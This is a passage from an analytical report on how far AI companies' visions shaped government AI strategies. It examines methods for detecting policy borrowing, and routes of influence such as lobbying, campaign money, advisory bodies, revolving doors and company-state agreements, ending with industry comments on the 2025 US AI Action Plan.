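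By 2020, governments routinely presented AI as inevitable. If a government did so again in 2025, that alone would not show that its officials had taken the idea from Altman or Amodei, because they could have found it in their country's previous strategy.

In their early strategies, governments were already saying, as the companies do, that AI would arrive and that rivals would build it. But they tended to say that the AI revolution had already begun, whereas Altman and Amodei predict a much more powerful kind of AI within a few years.

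The idea that AI will take the form of a single general model running in a datacentre seems to be mostly newer. In the passages that researchers quote, governments instead discuss factories, connected cars and medical care. The German government was also inconsistent about what AI was. Köstler and Ossewaarde found that it sometimes called AI as a whole a key technology, and at other times gave that label to particular applications, such as autonomous driving or text and data mining. A later strategy centred on large general models and their need for chips and power would have to get that idea from somewhere else, perhaps from a company's essay or from the success of ChatGPT after 2022.

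Business had some influence on the early strategies. Bareis and Katzenbach cite several studies which found that news coverage of AI featured business figures much more often than other groups and tended to showcase the latest products. Research on China found that companies were similarly dominant there, although the government did more of the promotion. An official who followed AI in the newspapers in 2017 was probably reading largely the industry's view of it.

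Business also had more direct access to government. One of the American documents summarizes a White House summit for American industry. *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems* records that the German government consulted interest groups on its national strategy.

German politicians had adopted a business vision before, with Industry 4.0. *The Vision of “Industrie 4.0” in the Making* describes how consultancies promoted the idea to politicians, who then did much of what the consultants recommended. It explains this through personal alliances, the consultancies' influence and an economic outlook that politicians and executives had shared for years, without assuming that anyone was directing events from above. If the same was true of AI, it may make little sense to ask whether a phrase in the 2018 strategy came from the government or from industry, because the two already thought alike.

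The general public had much less influence. *Missing Persons*, a study of 68 countries and the EU, found that about 43 of them had an AI strategy by October 2022. Only 18 countries had tried to involve their citizens in writing their strategies, and 13 had openly invited comments. Four provided evidence that the comments had helped shape the final text.

### What the strategies promised individuals

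The empowerment frame is harder to find in these documents, although they use some of its vocabulary. The Trump White House called AI "a tool to empower the American worker". The German government promised to promote freedom of action and self-determination "for each and every citizen", and the Portuguese government wanted its citizens to "thrive in an AI enabled world".

In most of the examples, however, the benefits would reach people through an institution. The Maltese government predicted personalised learning programmes for pupils, and the Danish government expected more individualised treatment for the sick. Schools and health services would presumably have provided these. The American example mentions workers in the same sentence as growth in American industry. One of the closest examples to a personal tool is a German plan to support technologies that advise consumers on their purchases,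 though this is much more modest than giving everyone a superintelligence.

In *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations*, Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma (2022) examined how 12 AI strategies treated people. Their sample closed in May 2020 and included strategies from the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. They found that most governments were mainly interested in creating new technology and gave less attention to whether people could use it or how it would fit into their lives. India's government used the slogan "AI for all" but neglected users' experience. In the researchers' view, this made people the objects of development and gave them no meaningful part in it.

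Guy Paltieli found that the strategies of democratic governments gave citizens a more active role. These governments suggested that AI could help democracies overcome some of their current difficulties. They treated citizens as autonomous, but also expected them to share personal data for the common good. Citizens would therefore contribute to a collective project, whereas Altman and Zuckerberg promise each person a tool for their own purposes.

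The closest match to the companies' personal assistant comes from China. In a 2018 report, a policy institute at Tsinghua University described AI as a "super assistant" and imagined people freed from routine work to live "a richer and more colorful life". Schmid and colleagues count this report among China's government documents, although a university institute wrote it. They also quote a 2020 White House warning that avoiding AI because of possible harms could mean "depriving individuals — or the Nation — of the significant benefits". Amodei later expressed a similar worry about people who opt out.

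None of these researchers was looking for the empowerment frame, so they may have missed other examples. But on their evidence, governments before 2021 rarely suggested that people would benefit mainly by having their own AI and deciding what to do with it. A later strategy that promised every citizen an assistant, or measured success by the number of users, would be a better reason to suspect company influence than one that called AI inevitable.

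## How can researchers tell whether a government took its vision from a company?

Suppose a government publishes a strategy promising every citizen an AI assistant, a few months after a company made the same promise. The government may have taken the idea from the company, or the two may have arrived at it in other ways. Researchers can apply five tests, which range from weak to strong.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
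|---|---|---|
| The texts resemble each other | The company and the government describe AI in the same way | Who had the idea first, or whether both took it from someone else |
| The company's text came first | The company did not copy the finished strategy | That officials read the company's text |
| A contact or channel existed | Officials had a chance to pick up the idea | That they used it |
| Officials or records name the company as the source | Someone in government connected the idea with the company | That the idea had any effect |
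| The borrowed idea changed a budget, rule or organisation | The vision has started to become embedded | Where the idea came from, unless other tests have shown that |

American guidance on AI in schools shows why one test is rarely enough. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 36 documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Wyoming's guidance repeats a template from the nonprofit TeachAI word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted the same template. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI. Among the 22 documents that credit contributors, 21 cite a nonprofit, but only seven name one as a contributor. A researcher who looked only for contacts, such as seats on a drafting committee, would have missed much of the borrowing.

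Researchers can't rely on publication dates alone to tell whether a company or a government had an idea first. A ministry may work on a strategy for a year before publishing it, and a company may brief officials on an idea long before its chief executive writes an essay about it. Early drafts are more useful because researchers can use them to find out when the idea entered the government's text.

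An official acknowledgement can also overstate influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 US federal rules, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. Similarly, in the school documents, states cited one another 61 times, but 53 of those citations only pointed readers to the other state's work. Conversely, officials may leave out a company's name to look independent.

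For the fifth test, researchers need evidence from after the strategy's publication. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course*, a review of research on AI sovereignty, notes that an announcement is evidence of a mandate, but that finding out how something operates requires an evaluation. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), which covers official AI documents from 13 African countries and the African Union, warns that such documents often contain visionary language that exceeds what governments can soon carry out. Researchers also have to ask whether the government would have spent the money anyway.

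### How much a shared phrase proves

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher has 200 national strategies and knows that companies influenced half of them, but not which half. Before she opens one, the chance that a company influenced it is 50%.

Suppose 100 of 200 national strategies were influenced by a company, and 80 of those 100 call AI inevitable, as do 60 of the others. A strategy that calls AI inevitable is then one of 140, of which 80 were influenced, so the chance that it was influenced rises from 50% to only 57%. If the strategy instead contains a much rarer phrase, found in 20 of the influenced strategies and one of the others, the chance is 20 in 21, or about 95%.

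The general rule is:

odds after seeing the phrase = odds before × (rate among influenced strategies ÷ rate among the others)

Finding the common phrase in a strategy multiplies the odds that a company influenced it by 80/60, or about 1.3, while finding the rare one multiplies them by 20. The resulting probability also depends on how many strategies companies influence overall. If they had influenced only a tenth, the common phrase would raise the probability from 10% to 13%, and the rare one would raise it to 69%.

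The result for the rare phrase also depends heavily on that single uninfluenced strategy. If ten of the 100 other governments had picked up the phrase from newspapers, the chance of influence would drop from 95% to 67%. Failing to find the phrase is weak evidence against influence, since most influenced strategies don't contain it. In the original example, its absence lowers the chance only from 50% to 45%.

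Adding up many weak clues can overstate the evidence if the clues tend to appear together. Five phrases as common as "inevitable" would raise the chance that a government took its vision from a company to 81% if they were independent of one another. They almost certainly aren't, because a government that calls AI inevitable will probably also write about a race and about falling behind.

Nobody knows the real percentages, and estimating them would require a group of strategies that companies had not influenced. The early strategies are a partial substitute, since governments were calling AI inevitable years before the essays by Altman and Amodei. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) provides another baseline. It uses the same scheme to sort definitions from a 2019 survey of AI researchers and from published policy documents. The AI researchers preferred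 to define AI by its technical functions, while the policy documents tended to compare it with human thinking and behaviour. If a later strategy describes AI as human-like, that is therefore weak evidence that officials had been reading about artificial general intelligence.

### Reading and comparing the texts

Most studies of national strategies begin with close reading. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), a typical example, is based on several readings of Ghana's strategy for 2025 to 2035. It assigns passages to the six components of a framework for education policy. It places references to training "AI-ready youth" under the policy's purpose, and interprets such passages as a sign of a workforce focus when they stress national skills more than classroom practice. Close reading can also show what a government left out, such as how teachers would assess pupils. But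 another reader might assign the same phrase to a different component.

Having several people code the same texts makes this problem visible. Two members of Memon's team coded all 36 school documents separately and agreed 86.3% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

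A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Memon and colleagues report 0.73, which implies that chance would have produced agreement roughly half the time. They then used a language model as a further check. Its codes differed from those the two coders had settled on in 145 of 1,080 cases, and on review the researchers decided that the model was right in 60 of them. So two careful readers still made a fair number of mistakes after talking through their differences. A high kappa also doesn't show where an idea came from.

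Software can search for borrowing in far more text than people can read. The simplest method is to count the strings of words that documents share. Memon and colleagues compared the state documents with TeachAI's guidance and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. This count can make the copying seem more extensive than it is because the phrases overlap, so one copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them.

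Counting strings misses paraphrases, which researchers can look for with embeddings. A model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Memon's team found 88 shared sentences that scored at least 0.98. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, a 2021 paper, relied more on human judgement, training models on 4,721 pairs of legislative passages that people had sorted into five classes. It suggested using the models to trace different bills to the same policy idea.

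Documents that use similar language can still have opposite aims. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, used embeddings to compare 91 policies, most of them American, with descriptions of 31 policy concerns. They also used keyword weighting, which picks out words that are common in one group of documents and rare elsewhere, and topic models, which group texts by theme. They note that their similarity scores show whether a topic is present, but not whether a text promotes or restricts it, so a strategy to win a race to superintelligence and a strategy to prevent such a race could get similar scores.

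Researchers need more than the finished texts to find out how an idea travelled. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) distinguishes three approaches. Researchers can compare a policy with what a group wanted (preference attainment), ask people which groups had influence, or reconstruct a decision step by step from sources such as drafts, meeting records and interviews (process tracing). Dür finds shortcomings in all three, but thinks researchers should not exaggerate the difficulty of measuring influence. Process tracing seems best suited to company visions because it can combine evidence from all five tests, but it is slow and depends on records that a government may not release.

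### Two large studies and their error checks

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for AI-related terms in many languages found 19,411 candidates, and a language model classified 5,317 of them as being about AI and work. The model then coded whether speakers presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what responses they wanted. Adoption and investment made up 55.2% of these responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers 2.3%.

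The lead human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.95. For the finer categories, the researchers used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a model applies wrong labels and when it misses right ones. F1 was 0.89 for threats and opportunities and 0.88 for responses. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement on relevance fell to 85.8% and kappa to 0.68. The model did not receive the speaker's party or the researchers' hypotheses, which should have reduced any bias towards the expected result, although the party may be clear from the speech itself.

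This study measures what politicians say about AI but does not try to trace where they got it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring borrowing. When a US federal agency makes a rule, it usually publishes a proposal, invites public comments and then issues a final version. The researchers gathered 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 2016 to 2026. In a sample of 1,000 matched comments and provisions, they used a language model to look for specific wording that appeared in the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal, and found it in 13.8% of cases. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the comment's concern in its own words.

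The study compares individual provisions, following Leahey's argument in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that whole documents are the wrong unit of analysis. That seems right for national strategies too, since a similarity score for 100 pages could easily miss one borrowed paragraph. But results for individual provisions seem to depend a lot on the sample and on how researchers match passages. Leahey's title gives a survival rate of one-third, while Spangher and colleagues report 57%.

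A person who could not see the model's labels reviewed 70 cases, including 51 that the model had labelled as direct borrowing. The reviewer confirmed 80% of those, or 86% counting close paraphrases. The reviewer also found borrowed language in most of the other 19 cases, so the true rate may be higher than 13.8%. In another check of several other steps, 97 of 102 labels were correct, but this check is less convincing because it relied on one person who could see the model's answers.

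One of the study's best examples of borrowing is about restricted airspace. The quoted part of the proposal set no yearly limit on the use of the airspace. A commenter wrote that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule limited it to 36 days. But the commenter was describing the government's plans and may well have got the figure from the government, so the match is not clear evidence of borrowing.

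### Other explanations for a match

When a strategy resembles a company's text, the simplest explanation is often that both drew on a common source. In the school study, 97% of the documents cover data privacy, but the states did not need to copy one another because the same federal privacy laws apply to all of them. National governments also share sources, including news reports, consultants and one another's strategies. Researchers can look for details that appear in both the company's text and the strategy but not in the likely common source.

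Governments also have their own reasons to agree with companies about AI. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour adoption, even after accounting for party family, country and year. They had expected this because governments are responsible for economic performance and for modernising public services. The comparison can't show that taking office changes a party's views, but it does suggest that a minister could become enthusiastic about AI without meeting anyone from a company.

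A policy that suits a company is poor evidence of regulatory capture, the steering of public policy towards an industry's interests and away from the public's. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), based on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems, notes that researchers know little about how often groups get what they want without actively lobbying for it. The company may just have been lucky if the government wanted the policy before the company asked for it.

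Ideas can also flow from the state to the company. Companies read national strategies and write proposals to please the officials who will judge them. If a government asks companies how to beat a rival country, their answers will be about beating that country. A later strategy will then resemble the companies' answers even though the government chose the theme. Spangher and colleagues remove some of these cases by excluding wording that was already in the proposal, but they can't remove ideas that officials had raised in speeches or private meetings. If a company's older texts show that it began to write about national security only after the government did, the government was probably the source.

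### If the companies are right

A company and a government may also agree because both are describing what is happening. An official who expected rapid AI progress in 2024 was right, wherever the expectation came from, because AI has advanced very fast since then. Altman predicted in 2025 that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they have. Research on AI politics now depends on this progress too. In July 2026, Chueri and Törnberg coded speeches from dozens of parliaments in two days, using a general-purpose model that they had not trained for the task.

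A correct forecast shared by a company and a government is weak evidence of borrowing, because an official who followed the technology closely could have reached the same conclusion independently. If the government repeated a company's wrong date or its unusual definition of AGI, the evidence would be stronger, because coincidence would be much less likely. Officials who learned something true from a company were still influenced by it, but that isn't necessarily a problem.

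The companies have forecast capabilities successfully, but this does not show that the pace, ownership and use of AI are already settled. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves now propose ways to slow or limit development. Some politicians want to go further. Chueri and Törnberg note that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a US federal moratorium on new AI datacentres. The companies do have a point about competition, since a country that slows down alone may not slow anyone else. A small country has almost no influence over when the most capable models improve, so its government would be fairly accurate to treat their arrival as given.

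That government can still decide whether its hospitals rent a foreign model or run their own, but the choice may become harder to reverse over time. Tran's *Who Can Change Course* describes what an essential public service may have to do to leave a cloud provider, including rewriting applications, moving large datasets and retraining staff. A government that believes it has no alternative to one company's system could sign a contract that eventually leaves it without one.

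People also disagree about how to use AI. In speeches that took a clear view of AI's effects on work, radical-left parties presented it as a threat about 90% of the time, while parties on the right presented it as an opportunity in 80 to 86% of cases. These politicians disagreed about what to do with AI even though they were all watching the same technology improve.

Researchers should code forecasts about AI separately from claims that a country has no choice in how to respond. A sentence such as "AI will soon outperform most experts" may be an official's own reading of the evidence. But evidence of rising capabilities does not explain a claim that the country has no choice but to put AI in every classroom, so researchers have more reason to ask where the official got that idea.

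## By what routes do company visions reach governments?

A company's vision can reach officials through lobbyists, campaign donors, fellow members of advisory boards, colleagues who used to work in the industry, technical briefings or signed agreements. Most of the evidence on these routes comes from research on regulatory capture. However, a vision can spread without capture, since a government could accept a company's picture of the future and still regulate the company strictly.

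### Two maps of industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts from January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American and came from Congress, universities and think tanks, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

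Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy, which includes lobbying, in 13. Ten mentioned industry's influence on academic research, nine its control of information, and seven the status of its executives. Agenda-setting is the closest of these to the transfer of a vision. Experts described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, which is the companies' claim that rivals will build advanced AI if we do not. But the category also includes activities such as proposing the metrics that regulators use, so the 15 interviews can't all be counted as evidence that a vision was transferred.

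Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep out competitors. The sample was small and not random, and a list shown to interviewees probably prompted some of their answers. The interviews took place a year before the second Trump administration.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. One mechanism is "government adopting industry framing", which they define as repeating or considering only industry's positions while diminishing others. It appeared most often alongside arguments about competitiveness, in eight articles.

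A news article can rarely show where a framing came from, though. A minister who says rules hurt competitiveness may have got the idea from a lobbyist or her own party. The counts also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers drew from their own discussion group, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people labelled each article. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture occurs or what it causes, so their list is more useful as a guide to where to look for capture.

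### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbyists get meetings partly because refusing one looks rude. One of Wei's interviewees said that politicians "kind of have to meet with" them. Trade associations make one company's position look like an industry consensus, and the same expert said governments are often very deferential to such a consensus. Another interviewee said companies tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

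OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to disclosures reviewed in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Over the same period, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million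 and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Both seem to be building the kind of permanent presence that Google and Microsoft already had.

Far more money has gone into elections. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical report from the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, puts donations by AI developers and a few wealthy individuals ahead of the 2026 midterms at over $180 million. The money went to groups that don't disclose their donors and to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates.

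The industry funded political groups with opposing aims. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit affiliated with Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred its donations from being spent on elections, although Amodei gave $1 million of his own to Public First.

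The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using election filings, counts a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

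After that race the networks became cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Their largest expenditure in those races, $4.8 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI datacentres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

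Campaign money therefore looks like a poor way to spread a vision, at least among voters, but it might still influence politicians by deterrence. Sledge traces this model to the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a huge fund in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured rules it disliked. Researchers would struggle to detect such deterrence, because a member of Congress who drops a bill after seeing $8 million spent against Bores leaves no record of her reason.

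Supporting regulation can also serve a company's interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that platforms which call for rules often help write them, and so turn public fear into protection from competitors. That is a fair reason to look closely at what Anthropic supports. But only three of Wei's interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

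### Advisory bodies and drafting groups

Governments invite companies onto advisory boards, expert forums and standards committees because the companies know the technology. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone drafts a law is potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like, and that the most powerful companies could be more involved then than others.

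The US Senate's AI Insight Forums, which majority leader Chuck Schumer organised in 2023, are one documented route. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the opening forum, and it had recently hired Schumer's top aide as a policy executive. The hire may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but Schumer might have invited two people from the company anyway.

Company influence is easier to trace in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI than at a private dinner, because the code went through several drafts that anyone can compare with what the companies asked for. Companies took part in the drafting, and Birhane and colleagues write that the code became weaker at each stage, until its protections for human rights were optional. Their source is a commentary by critics of the code, and a weaker draft could also reflect what member states wanted.

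Participation can also narrow what gets debated. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have better statistics. A British expert said that this turns a political issue, in which many groups have a stake, into a job for specialists. A board that spends its meetings on how to test large models is unlikely to ask whether the country should want them. Its members could disagree with the companies about every test without questioning the framing of advanced AI as inevitable.

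### People who change employers

Officials who join companies take their contacts and knowledge of procedure with them, and people who move from companies into government may bring the industry's assumptions. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of this "revolving door" in the news reports they studied: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, officials still held a stake in a company while in office.

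Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. After leaving office, he took a stake in the French AI company Mistral and advised it (Wei and colleagues call him a co-founder). He then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some of the Act's requirements. Because he had a public record before he joined the company, his case comes closer than most to showing that a new job changes a person's position. It is weaker evidence of how an American company's vision spreads, because lobbyists for European AI companies were appealing to national interests, and the hope of a home-grown rival to OpenAI would have attracted French politicians without O's lobbying.

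Companies also help pay for staff inside government, including some technical posts in Congress that have no public funding. One interviewee who had worked in Congress said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because experts see the flaws in bad bills or because they share the industry's outlook, and the interviews don't show which.

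The outlooks of companies and governments can converge without anyone changing jobs. Seven experts mentioned the status of AI executives, and one said that politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". The history of Industry 4.0 in Germany suggests that this kind of influence may be strong and hard to document.

### Technical information

Companies know things about their models that regulators don't, including what data they trained on and what went wrong in testing. They can withhold this information or release only the flattering parts. Wei's interviewees gave the example of OpenAI, which published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, even though other developers were still releasing such details. Companies also share hand-picked examples of responsible use. One expert said these examples make rules seem less necessary and shape officials' idea of good practice.

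A different worry is that companies might overwhelm regulators with evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026, Tran and colleagues tested this using public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies. The consultation on the 2025 AI Action Plan used the same kind of procedure. After removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they used a language model to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

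Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individual members of the public. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities about 2.4 times as many. For research articles alone, the universities' rate was roughly eight times higher than businesses'. Businesses mostly cited websites.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies they represent did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing informally and associations arguing in the terms that agencies use. The researchers found no reliable difference in how often businesses and other commenters cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so more. Thirty-eight organisations, ten of them businesses, accounted for 55% of all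 self-citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of capturing regulators with information. This agrees with Wei's interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. But counting citations misses the companies' main advantage, which is knowledge that only they have. A company that reports how its own unreleased model behaves has nothing to cite, and it can do so in a private meeting. The researchers also did not measure whether any of the evidence affected the regulators. Capture through exclusive knowledge is more plausible than capture through public comments, but their study leaves it largely untested.

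### Agreements between companies and states

Agreements are easier to trace than the other routes because both sides usually announce them. In May 2025, OpenAI set up OpenAI for Countries, a programme for making such agreements. It offered governments help building datacentres in their own countries, a customised ChatGPT for their citizens and a fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would share the cost and invest in Stargate, OpenAI's datacentre project. The company presented the programme as a democratic alternative to AI from authoritarian states.

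That offer turns much of the companies' vision into a list of deliverables. It is based on the assumptions that AI means large models in datacentres, that a rival will otherwise supply them, and that citizens benefit when each of them has an assistant. The United Arab Emirates became the first partner the same month. OpenAI announced a large datacentre in Abu Dhabi and said that the country would enable ChatGPT nationwide. Some news outlets took this to mean a free premium subscription for every resident, which was not part of the announcement.

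The British government has signed more modest agreements: a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. In the second, OpenAI agreed to explore investment in British datacentres and to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The government agreed to look for places to use OpenAI's models in public services. Neither memorandum is legally binding or sets a price, and the government kept its procurement decisions separate.

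Even so, a memorandum can come before paid work. In January 2026 the government selected Anthropic to help build and test an assistant for its GOV.UK website, starting with support for job seekers. Anthropic might have won that role without the memorandum, but by then its staff had spent almost a year discussing with officials how its model, Claude, could improve public services. A competitor without an agreement would have had less chance to influence what the government thought it needed.

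Estonia went further towards personal access. From September 2025, its AI Leap programme was to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers access to AI tools, with OpenAI supplying a version of ChatGPT for education. This comes close to turning the empowerment frame into procurement, because the state arranges an assistant for each pupil and can count the users. The programme also has Estonian origins. Its name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into the country's schools in the 1990s, and the plan includes training for teachers. The government probably believed in this kind of programme before OpenAI became involved.

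In the United States, the first users were civil servants. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic followed with a similar price for Claude. The agencies committed almost no money, and the companies gave up some revenue to gain many new users. The main cost to agencies would come later, if staff had reorganised their work around one product by the time the company charged a normal price.

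These agreements only partly turn the empowerment frame into procurement. Estonia and the Emirates arranged access for individuals. The British memoranda mostly concern the civil service, infrastructure and security, so people would benefit through public institutions, as they would have under the strategies of 2017 to 2020. The agreements also depart from the companies' claim, made in the essays, that the user decides how to use AI. When a ministry signs an agreement, it decides which assistant a pupil gets, and the company decides how that assistant behaves.

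Agreements of this kind can also create dependence. Birhane and colleagues cite research finding that partnerships to redesign public digital infrastructure can tie government agencies to a company. A country with its own datacentre would be somewhat less dependent, but if the datacentre runs OpenAI's models, the country still relies on OpenAI for the next version.

### Should governments keep their distance?

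In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal, who directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that US policymakers should build strong relationships with leading AI companies and support innovation, partly to keep the American lead over China. He points out that a few companies have the ability to build the most capable models and most of the insight into their weaknesses, which makes them "indispensable partners". A government that kept its distance from them could miss a dramatic advance or a dangerous flaw.

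His argument about knowledge is hard to dismiss, and capture researchers accept much of it. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators expertise and advance knowledge of new developments. They count industry influence as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public interest. A company that persuades a ministry to test models for dangerous capabilities has influenced policy, but it may have made the public safer.

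Segal also warns that companies could set technical standards that pre-empt governments, or cut weaker states off from models in a dispute over tax or regulation. He wants a "productive and predictable balance of power" rather than deference to companies, but says that no such balance exists. His example is the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the American military was using its model to support operations in Iran. A state that can do this to a supplier it depends on is hardly controlled by that supplier, though few other governments have that kind of power over an American company.

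He is less convincing when he argues that because officials need the companies' knowledge, they should give the companies the regulatory environment needed to innovate. Officials need to know what a model can do, but not what the company thinks about how schools should use it or what happens to a country that waits. In practice companies offer both together, and a legislator without her own experts has no good way to separate them. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials, who gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited their employer.

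Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funded independently of industry. Britain's AI Security Institute is one attempt at this, although it too depends on companies for access to their models. Industry also has far more resources. According to Segal, the US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

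## What did the 2025 US AI Action Plan take from company proposals?

Before the US government wrote its national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), it asked companies and the public for proposals, which it later published. Anyone can therefore compare the companies' requests with the finished plan.

The administration had chosen its main aims before it invited comments on the plan, so commenters already knew what kind of answer the government wanted. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited comments on what the plan should include. According to NITRD, the federal programme that helped run the consultation,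 the plan was meant to sustain American dominance and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies.

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) set a deadline of 15 March for comments, and the government published 10,068 of them in April. The plan came out on 23 July, along with three executive orders. One restricts federal purchases of "woke AI", one speeds up permits for datacentres, and one promotes exports of American AI technology. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, notes that the orders bind federal agencies but the plan is only advisory.

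### Two studies of the comments

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 of the comments. Of these, 16 came from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors and their associations, six from industry associations, three from companies in other sectors, and 11 from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all 10,068 comments by type of author and by worldview. The six worldviews included "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk", and a comment could be assigned two.

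In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of author about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85% of the time. The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, which left 9,583. Large technology companies wrote 16 of these, smaller technology companies and investors wrote 249, and "civil society" wrote 9,318.

Industry broadly agreed on American leadership, more infrastructure and few binding rules. Many companies also wanted a federal law that would override state laws, known as preemption. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while Microsoft and IBM gave more weight to trust and voluntary standards. Investors were the most hostile to regulation, and one firm, True Ventures, called impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Unlike most companies, Anthropic argued for safety requirements.

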